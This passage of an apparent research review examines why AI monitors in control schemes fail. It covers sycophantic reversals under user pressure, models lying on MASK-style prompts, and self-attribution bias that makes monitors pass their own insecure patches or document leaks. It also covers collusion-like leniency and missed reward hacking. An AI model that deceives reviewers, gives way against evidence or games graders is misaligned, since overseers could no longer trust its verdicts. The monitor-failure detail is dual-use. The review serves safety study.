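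A model may also have good reason to change its mind. *BASIL* (2025) objects that prompts designed to provoke sycophancy can contain valid evidence, so a changed answer may be a rational update. Suppose a monitor is 70% sure that some code is safe, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time says that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the code is unsafe rises from 30% to 63%:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

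The monitor should change its verdict. If it had started out 95% sure that the code was safe, the same objection would raise the probability of a fault to only about 17%, and a changed verdict would need some other explanation. The same reasoning applies to the mathematician from Berkeley. If the biography is true, the user's opinion is evidence, and a model that defers to it may not be lying.

Evidence is mixed on whether models "know" better when they give sycophantic answers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared the written reasoning and final answers of models that handle both images and text. The reasoning and the answer nearly always agreed, whereas models that knew better might be expected to reason soundly and then give a sycophantic answer. Their rates of sycophancy differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points after a single user message and 0.77 points under repeated pressure.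 This suggests that a sycophantic model has usually been persuaded by the time it answers. However, written reasoning is also an output, and pressure from the user may distort it just as it distorts the answer.

Mythos 5.1 supports the opposing view, because it identified claims as false in its reasoning before asserting them. But it was following a system prompt, not giving way to a user who sincerely disagreed, so the case shows only that a model can knowingly say false things, not that sycophantic models usually do. In MASK's consistency checks, larger models give consistent neutral answers more often than smaller ones, which makes it more reasonable to say that the larger models have beliefs. A weak monitor is therefore more likely to be in the position that the uncertainty view describes.

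The dispute probably has no general answer, but developers can investigate particular cases. If a monitor repeatedly flags some code under neutral questioning, approves it when the code's author objects without giving a reason, and flags it again once the author is no longer present, it is hard not to call the approval dishonest. If its verdicts already varied under neutral questioning, the problem is mainly unreliability. If the author's objection contained a good argument, the monitor may have done nothing wrong.

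*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy without referring to what a model believes. Under its definition, a model is sycophantic when it affirms a user's views, preferences or self-image in a way that weakens independent reasoning or appropriate correction. Legitimate updating on evidence does not count. A monitor can therefore be sycophantic without lying or even making a factual error.

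### What scheming requires and lying does not

Scheming requires a concealed aim that the model pursues over time, but a model can lie under momentary pressure without one. In a typical MASK example, the prompt contains the reason to lie, the model completes the lie in one reply, and whoever wrote the prompt knows what they asked for. The model needs no goal that lasts beyond the conversation.

GPT-4o often acknowledged a false statement as soon as a follow-up question removed the pressure. A schemer whose plan depended on the falsehood would have reason to maintain it, particularly when asked directly. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra drew a related contrast between schemers, who have their own agendas, and sycophants. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes her description of sycophants as people who want to make you happy in the short term or satisfy the letter of your instructions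 "regardless of long-term consequences".

A high rate of lying under pressure is also weak evidence of scheming. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, describes how xAI set a 50% limit on the dishonesty rate as part of its approach to loss of control, then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was no serious concern for a model meant for coding. A model can easily exceed such a limit by writing falsehoods on request, without any wish to escape control. It could also stay below the limit while scheming if it answered MASK's questions truthfully.

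Lying also takes much less ability than scheming. A small model could fail every question on Shlegeris's quiz about betraying its developers and still say that a piece of code is fine when it knows the code is faulty, because the prompt made that the easier answer. Llama-2-7B, far too weak to be a plausible schemer, lied on MASK even after the researchers told it to be honest.

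## Sycophancy in a model that reviews work

A monitor often has to report unwelcome findings, such as that a programmer's code is unsafe or that a release must wait. Sycophancy makes it less likely to do so, whether or not the resulting verdict counts as dishonest. Ordinary training can produce sycophancy, so even a trusted monitor can be sycophantic.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually build a chat assistant by training a model to predict text, then fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these choices and give each answer a score. Finally, they train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often. A monitor built from such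 an assistant has gone through the same training.

Suppose that a user states a false belief, and the raters see one answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it. They may prefer the agreeing answer because it seems more supportive, or because they share the misconception. If enough of them do, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. The final step can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mathematics. In the simplest case, where every agreeing answer earns one score and every correcting answer another, their result reduces to:

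odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^β

Here p is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 4. With p = 0.6 and β = 1, it will agree 27% of the time after training. With the same rater preference and β = 5, it will agree 65% of the time. If raters lean towards correction, training makes agreement rarer. If the model never agreed with the false belief before training, there is no agreement for training to amplify.

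In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

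Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had used a similar preference model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

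More recent reward models show the same weakness on a minority of questions. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had another model answer each question several times and kept the highest-scoring response. As the theory predicts, this increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

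Human preferences may not be the main cause of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The earlier fine-tuning stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples, including the datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy. These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

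*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, also found only a weak preference for agreement. In three datasets of human choices, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

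The same study shows that automated raters can also reward agreement. A language model wrote grading guides for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of the guides penalised answers that challenged the user. The researchers trained a small Llama model on each of 20 such guides. On average, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers chose the 20 qualities because these seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, a company that trains its monitor to be "supportive" of programmers could make it more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't.

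These studies support the mechanism but do not show how much sycophancy it explains. A model can be sycophantic even without preference training, which matters when choosing a monitor.

### Why approval is a poor test

People tend to like sycophantic models, which makes the problem hard to notice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This probably means 49 percentage points, because the paper's charts show such gaps as differences from the human rate. One dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed them in 51% of cases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported nearly the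 same figures in a preprint with the same title, so the models are now more than a year old.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the non-sycophantic one. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

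Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live chat and one of the other experiments they reported 6–9% more trust in the model that wrote them. They often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". However, the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from people liking affirmation and how much from disliking criticism.

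None of the participants was having work reviewed, but programmers may well react the same way. A company that chooses its monitor by asking the people whose code will be checked could end up with the most lenient one.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 with an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

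Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over its testers' impressions and released the update, then began a full rollback four days later. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the user figures look good.

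This is a company's early explanation of its own error, and outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed. The gap in testing is clearer, and developers' tests of monitors could easily have the same gap. A miss rate on planted bugs will not reveal sycophancy if the test prompts never mention what answer anyone hopes to hear.

### Whom a monitor might please

A chat assistant usually has one person to please, but a monitor may have three parties to please: the operator who writes its instructions, the author of the work, and a human who disputes its verdict. A monitor that tries to please the author or the human disputing its verdict will mostly pass bad work, which raises the miss rate. Trying to please the operator could also raise the false alarm rate if the operator expects to find problems.

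An operator might write in the prompt that some code comes from a reliable team and should be fine. The evidence on how this would affect a monitor is indirect, because none of the studies discussed here tells a judge which verdict is expected and measures how its error rates change. Claude Mythos 5.1 was willing to state falsehoods that its system prompt called for, which shows that an operator's wishes can lead a model to contradict information it has. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models as legal advisers, reports that models can base their analysis on a client's unverified account and then use their legal knowledge to support it. A monitor might treat the claim about the reliable team in the same way. But clients expect a lawyer to take their side to some extent, which is not part of a monitor's role.

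Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants commented more positively on the same text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negatively when the user claimed to dislike it. These were 2023 models, and the test measured the tone of their comments, which can be positive even when a reviewer marks the work wrong.

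In a newer study of users in general, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, on messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

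In a control scheme, however, the author is usually another AI model. Neither study tests whether a judge tries to please an AI author, so evidence that models flatter human authors may not apply to AI authors. A judge's leniency towards its own output is a separate problem.

The evidence is most direct for the case where a human disputes a model's verdict. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where two models disagreed. In one condition, a user objected to a model's answer and presented the other model's reasoning. In another, the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them. On average, the models adopted the other answer in 56.1% of cases when a user presented it and 43.6% when they compared the two side by side. The argument was the same in both conditions, so its merits cannot explain the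 difference.

The next table separates cases where the model's first answer was correct from cases where it was wrong. The figures are averages over the eight models.

| | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A user objected | 45% | 66% |
| The model compared both answers | 31% | 56% |

The pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-4o mini switched more often in the side-by-side comparison, and for two other models the overall difference was not statistically significant. A company also can't infer from a monitor's size how often it will give way to a programmer. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family, gave way to users in 74.6% of cases, but the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini did so in 34.4%, slightly less often than the full GPT-4.1.

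The models in this experiment answered exam-style questions and then received scripted objections to their answers. A monitor that flags code and then receives an objection from the code's author is in a similar position, although it may have less information for deciding who is right than a model answering a question with four options.

### Remedies and their side effects

Kim and Khashabi suggest handling a disagreement as a fresh evaluation in a new session. For a monitor, this would mean showing a new copy of the model the code, the original verdict and the objection together, instead of letting the programmer argue with the monitor. As the table shows, the models gave up fewer correct answers with the side-by-side comparison, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones. In the experiment, where about half the original answers were correct, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Final accuracy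 was about 62% with the side-by-side comparison and 61% with the user's objection.

The benefit is larger if the monitor is usually right. Suppose that it is right in 90% of disputed cases and that the rates in the table apply:

- After a user's objection: 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.66 ≈ 56% right
- After a side-by-side comparison: 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.56 ≈ 68% right

Both results are much worse than keeping the original verdict, which would be right 90% of the time. A monitor this reliable should probably not reconsider its own verdicts at all, and someone else can decide the dispute.

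Another simple measure is to leave out personal information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding user profiles when a task calls for factual correction, which in their tests would have avoided the seven-point average increase. Most code reviews don't depend on who wrote the code, but removing the name would cause errors in those that do, such as when the monitor must check whether the author had permission to change a payment system.

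An operator could also tell the monitor that disagreement is welcome. In the same tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. But the messages also differed in other ways, so the gap does not show how much such an instruction would help.

Developers who train their own monitor can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, of all the ways to stop this stage of training from increasing sycophancy, theirs changes the trained model least. They have not tested the proposal in a full training run, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement. It also would not remove sycophancy that comes from earlier stages, which may be most of the sycophancy if Yang and colleagues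 are right.

*MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that intervenes while a model is reasoning. Every few sentences, the method reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and estimates how far the reasoning is drifting towards an answer that the prompt suggests. If the estimate passes a threshold, the method adjusts the activations to counter the drift, more strongly the higher the estimate.

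The researchers tested this on questions whose prompts hinted at a wrong answer. On a general-knowledge benchmark, when the user suggested a wrong answer, a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters answered 38.1% of questions correctly without MONICA and 43.6% with it. For three other kinds of hint, such as an answer left in the prompt's metadata, MONICA raised accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. Each of the four rival methods, which included fine-tuning and having the model check its own answer, lowered accuracy for at least one kind of hint.

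MONICA reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With it, three small models still matched the user's wrong suggestion an average of 34.2% of the time on the same benchmark, slightly more than the 33.8% for self-checking. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a company could not apply it to a monitor it uses only through another firm's interface.

For reviewing, the larger uncertainty is how the method would affect a model's response to valid objections. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the suggested answer was always wrong, so resisting it could only help. But a programmer who disputes a verdict is sometimes right, and a monitor that resists every suggestion would keep raising the same false alarm. A company could check for this by running its monitor on the same good and bad code with and without a stated opinion, making some of the opinions correct, and comparing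 how often it flags good code and passes bad code.

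## Leniency towards its own output

A monitor can be lenient towards its own work even when there is nobody to please. Developers often have the same model do the work and judge it. Coding agents review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and assistants judge whether their own next action is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges an action differently when the conversation makes the action look like its own. It often does, and this can make a good monitor noticeably worse.

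### The same action in different positions

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some written by the user and some by the model. The researchers asked models to rate actions in three formats:

- **Fresh context:** a new conversation in which the user's message contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
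- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it within a single reply.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the same action more favourably when the action appears in its own turn than when it appears in a fresh context. Since the action is the same, its quality and style cannot explain the difference.

The study covered 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and four main datasets:

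| Dataset | What the model rates |
|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for real software issues, which a test suite can show to be right or wrong |
| Code risk | Insecure patches, written after the researchers planted comments in the code that posed as notes from its maintainers |
| Computer use | Actions in 200 prewritten scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails |
| Email agent | Actions by an assistant that handles company email and can leak confidential documents |

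When the model rated the correctness of code patches from a fresh context, its ratings separated good patches from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. An AUROC of 0.89 means the model would misrank about 11 in 100 random pairs of a good and a bad patch, compared with about 1 in 100 from a fresh context.

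Ratings rose most for incorrect patches, where inflation is most harmful. Suppose a monitor blocks any patch it rates below 5 out of 10. If a faulty patch gets a 3 in a fresh context but a 6 when presented as the model's own work, it gets through only because of how it was presented. In one code-risk setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, the project's earlier workshop paper, reports a smaller effect. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

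Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering had no consistent effect on the bias. In a fresh context, changing whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody typically moved the model's average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Deleting the author's name from a review prompt would therefore not remove the bias if the patch was still in the model's own turn.

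The tasks were short and the prompts simple, so the results don't show how large the bias would be after hours of autonomous work.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss it

Khullar and colleagues also varied whether the model had actually produced the action it rated. In "on-policy" tests, the model rated something it had just generated. In "off-policy" tests, it rated stored work from another source, which the researchers could paste into the model's turn as if the model had written it.

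The bias was usually much weaker on fixed examples. For code correctness, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patch appeared in the monitor's own turn. This argues against the simplest explanation, that a follow-up question invites milder ratings, because other models' patches would then have benefited too. In a reply to comments on the LessWrong post about *Self-Attribution Bias*, one of the researchers points out that models also showed little leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context. The bias was generally strong only when the model had written the patch and the patch appeared in its own turn.

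The researchers did not establish the mechanism, but they infer that a model recognises its own answer. They compare the effect to the way people defend decisions they have already made.

Developers usually prefer to test monitors on fixed examples, because they can label each one once and reuse it for every monitor. But if a monitor will review its own work in deployment, examples it didn't write don't measure its leniency towards that work. Its developers would see an AUROC of 0.99, choose a threshold based on it, and then deploy a monitor whose AUROC is 0.89. To detect this drop, a control evaluation would have to let the monitor produce new work and rate it in exactly the format planned for deployment.

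The paper is inconsistent about which model rated the code in this comparison. According to one figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code in the live test and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the other, so the change of monitor could explain part of the gap. However, a comparison across many pairs of models shows the same pattern, with the inflation concentrated where a model rates its own patches.

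The bias can appear even with fixed examples, as it did in the computer-use scenarios, all of which the researchers had written in advance. But with prewritten ethical essays, seven of the ten models were harsher when the essay appeared to be their own. A developer who tested only on those essays could conclude that most of these models judge their own work too harshly.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a much larger effect of position, using errors that the models had not made. If a user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will typically correct it. If the same statement appears in the model's own turn, the model may stop without correcting it. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, putting an error in the model's turn reduced the rate of correction by an average of 64.5%. With that reduction, a model that corrected 80% of errors in the user's message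 would correct only about 28% of those in its own turn.

Tsui attributes this to training data, which contains few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the gap by 76%, and models trained to reason at length had little or no gap. These results partly conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found that bias persisted in reasoning models and was usually weak on other models' work. But the tasks differ, because Tsui measured whether a model corrects an error unprompted, whereas a monitor is told to judge.

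Leniency also seems to depend on what the model must decide. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered models corrections to drafts they had written earlier in the same conversation. A program had confirmed that each correction fixed a real fault. The models rejected 15.3% of the corrections, while other models, shown the same drafts and corrections in fresh conversations, rejected 20.4%. With only 85 drafts, the difference could be chance, and some of the outside models were much stricter than others. Still, the models showed no sign of defending their own work. Accepting a specific correction may be easier than finding the fault unaided, which is what a monitor usually has to do.

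### Self-preference and family preference

Researchers study two other biases that are easy to confuse with self-attribution bias. The three differ in what the researchers compare.

| Bias | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | One model's ratings of the same action, in its own turn and in a fresh context |
| Self-preference | One model's verdicts on its own text and on text from other sources |
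| Family preference | Verdicts on the same text from judges in the author's model family and judges from other families |

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 disproportionately favoured their own news summaries over those by other models and by people. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own work, self-preference rose and fell with that ability. Models probably recognise their work partly by its style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing just two words in a text made models less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer those answers when they were wrong.

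A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and coding questions with known answers, and found that strong models mostly favoured their own answers when those were better. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models were more likely than weak ones to prefer them to correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of such cases on one maths benchmark.

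Even this may not be favouritism, because a model that got a question wrong is poorly placed to judge anyone's answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the replacement just as often, having written the original cannot be the reason. In repeats of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. In the news-summary tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries even more than their own. Some larger models still showed a clear bias towards their own output on some tasks.

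The evidence for self-preference is therefore weaker than it first appeared. This criticism doesn't apply to self-attribution bias, because the judge assesses the same patch in both formats, however hard that patch is to assess.

Family preference matters more for a typical trusted monitor, which may be a smaller relative of the untrusted model it checks. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models choose between pairs of answers that none of the judges had written. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the others. Across the four families, this same-family advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

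Familiar wording may explain much of this bias. Judges predicted text from their own model family more easily, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability caused the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.

These judges compared ordinary answers and were not looking for backdoors. If the preference carries over to monitoring, it would make a monitor slightly more likely to pass bad work from a related model. Giving the monitor a fresh context would not remove the preference, because the judges in these studies were already reading the answers in a fresh context.

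### Collusion-like failures without scheming

AI control researchers worry that a scheming monitor might recognise another copy of itself and deliberately let that copy's harmful actions pass. Self-attribution bias has a similar result, because the monitor is most lenient towards the actions it produced. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that the models they tested were scheming, and conclude that "ruling out intentional scheming is insufficient to rule out collusion-like failures".

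A monitor with self-attribution bias is more lenient towards its own work even if it never colludes. Developers who trust it not to collude may also wrongly expect its errors not to depend on whose work it is reading. This bias does not fit neatly into Järviniemi's division between failures of capability and failures of trust. The monitor can recognise the danger, as its ratings in a fresh context show, but nothing suggests that it conceals the danger on purpose.

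If a monitor passes its own harmful actions but flags the same actions from other models, the pattern suggests collusion but doesn't prove it. Developers could investigate by showing the monitor the actions in a fresh context. If the leniency disappeared, self-attribution bias would be a plausible explanation, though a scheming monitor might behave the same way.

### Using one model as worker and checker

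If a company cannot rule out that a model is scheming, it cannot trust a copy of that model either, whatever format it uses. But trusted models sometimes check their own work too. For example, a trusted model might rewrite a suspicious piece of code and then have to confirm that the new version is safe. Asking for that confirmation in the same conversation recreates the conditions under which Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias, although it is simple and lets the system reuse computation it has already done on the text.

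The paper recommends copying the action and the relevant transcript into a new context before asking the model for a verdict. In its code-correctness test, this format had an AUROC of 0.99. It takes more compute, since the model must read everything again, but it requires no new training or second model.

Evidence from ordinary reviewing suggests that the benefit of having a model review its work in a new session may be small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, and had a model review each piece either in the session that produced it or in a new one. The new session scored 28.6% and the original 27.1% on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false reports, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also weak because the reviewer in the new session did not see the original request,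 and Song discarded one of the three same-session runs after doubts about where its records came from.

A separate review can still be worthwhile. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 116 programming problems and had a separate call to the same model correct each draft. GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's stayed at 91.4% because it fixed three programs and broke three others. Switching to a different reviewer doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-5.5's corrections lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts to 82.8%. The experiment didn't test review within the same conversation, so it doesn't show how much the fresh context contributed.

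A fresh context can help only with errors that the model can recognise. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Explicit instructions to look for errors might have raised that figure, but they don't guarantee that a model will find them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten recent coding agents whether finished code was correct, without telling them who had written it. The agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven of the ten accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, which included other models' work as well as their own.

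## How often monitors and editors simply get it wrong

A monitor can also be wrong without favouring anyone. It may fail to recognise an unsafe function, misread what a program does, or object to something harmless. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors to measure how often this happens.

The benchmark contains 1,505 pairs of outputs. Both outputs in a pair answer the same request, but only one of them misbehaves, so a monitor can't score well just by recognising suspicious requests. The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

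| Category | Pairs | Example of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 586 | A program does its job but contains a security flaw |
| Sycophancy and bias | 481 | A model gives a wrong answer because the prompt suggested it |
| Specification gaming | 438 | A program contains the answers a test expects instead of working them out |

Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is set or graded. The researchers created the loopholes themselves, for example by telling a model that the system would trust the model's own report on whether the tests had passed. Two annotators had to agree that a response was gaming the task. For the sycophancy cases, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly without a misleading hint and incorrectly with one, which rules out simple ignorance as the reason for the wrong answers.

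The monitors' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Choosing a monitor is therefore partly a choice between kinds of error, though some models did worse than others on both. Most of the models cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so a company could afford to run them on everything. They are also about a year old or more.

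Monitors caught safety violations most easily and often missed sycophancy and bias. The researchers suggest that a flawed line of code is easy to point to, whereas a hint's influence can be spread across a chain of reasoning. Some of the test questions also came from a graduate-level science test, and a monitor that can't answer such a question may miss a wrong answer.

### Asking for evidence

The researchers tried two main prompts. One asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, and the other also asked the monitor to quote the passages that justified an alarm. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the monitors with the fewest misses.

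| | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with quotes | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 6% | 1% | 40% | 66% |
| Sycophancy and bias | 24% | 17% | 18% | 36% |
| Specification gaming | 21% | 5% | 55% | 75% |

Asking for quotes reduced misses but made false alarms much more common, because a monitor that looks for a suspicious passage will usually find one. This happened even though the prompt told the monitor to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. But with quotes, Qwen3-14B missed fewer safety violations and also raised slightly fewer false alarms about them.

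Showing a monitor labelled examples first often had a similar drawback. GPT-4o-mini's overall miss rate fell from 36% to 18%, but its false alarm rate rose from 32% to 48%. Prompts like these mostly make a monitor flag more of everything, harmful or not, much as lowering its threshold would.

### Training on known faults

Fine-tuning a monitor, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of insecure code reduced its miss rate on such code from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But the trained monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code.

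Repeating the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B helps to explain this result. Before training, that model flagged 57% of the code that gamed its task and 47% of the acceptable code, so it could barely tell them apart. After training on insecure code, it flagged 10% and 1%. It had apparently learned to flag only the fault it was trained on. When it did flag code for gaming, it was more likely to be right than before, but it missed 90% of the code that gamed its task.

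Even after training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the smaller model missed 70% of specification gaming, which the paper treats as a category the model had not seen in training. It had missed 49% before any training. After fine-tuning on sycophantic answers, the monitor missed little in almost any category, but it flagged most of what it read, with false alarm rates ranging from 64% to 93%.

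UK AISI's plan to train trusted monitors in narrow skills looks feasible on this evidence, since the training worked very well for the fault it targeted. But developers would have to retest the monitor on every other fault they expect it to catch, because it may have become worse at catching those.

### A monitor in everyday use

More recent figures come from a deployed monitor, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the commands issued by Claude Code, a coding agent, and blocks commands that look dangerous. Anthropic tuned it to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way, rather than an agent pursuing its own goals.

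The monitor blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. It also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the monitor might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. More programming knowledge wouldn't necessarily correct this kind of error, because it is a misjudgement of what the user meant.

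A monitor can make many such errors and still do better than people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task and approved or blocked the agent's commands. Each tester was shown one clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor blocked 89%. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects.

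Monitors sometimes make errors because they lack the information they need. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a small test in which a model had to detect reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. The model could read what the agent had done, but not the records showing how the agent got its score. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing.

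Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help, though. When Anthropic also showed its monitor the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the monitor did worse on overeager actions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its detectors sometimes passed a hack because the user in the transcript seemed satisfied, or because the agent had been open about the weaknesses of its code. In other cases, they identified the bad code but classified it as poor engineering rather than a hack.

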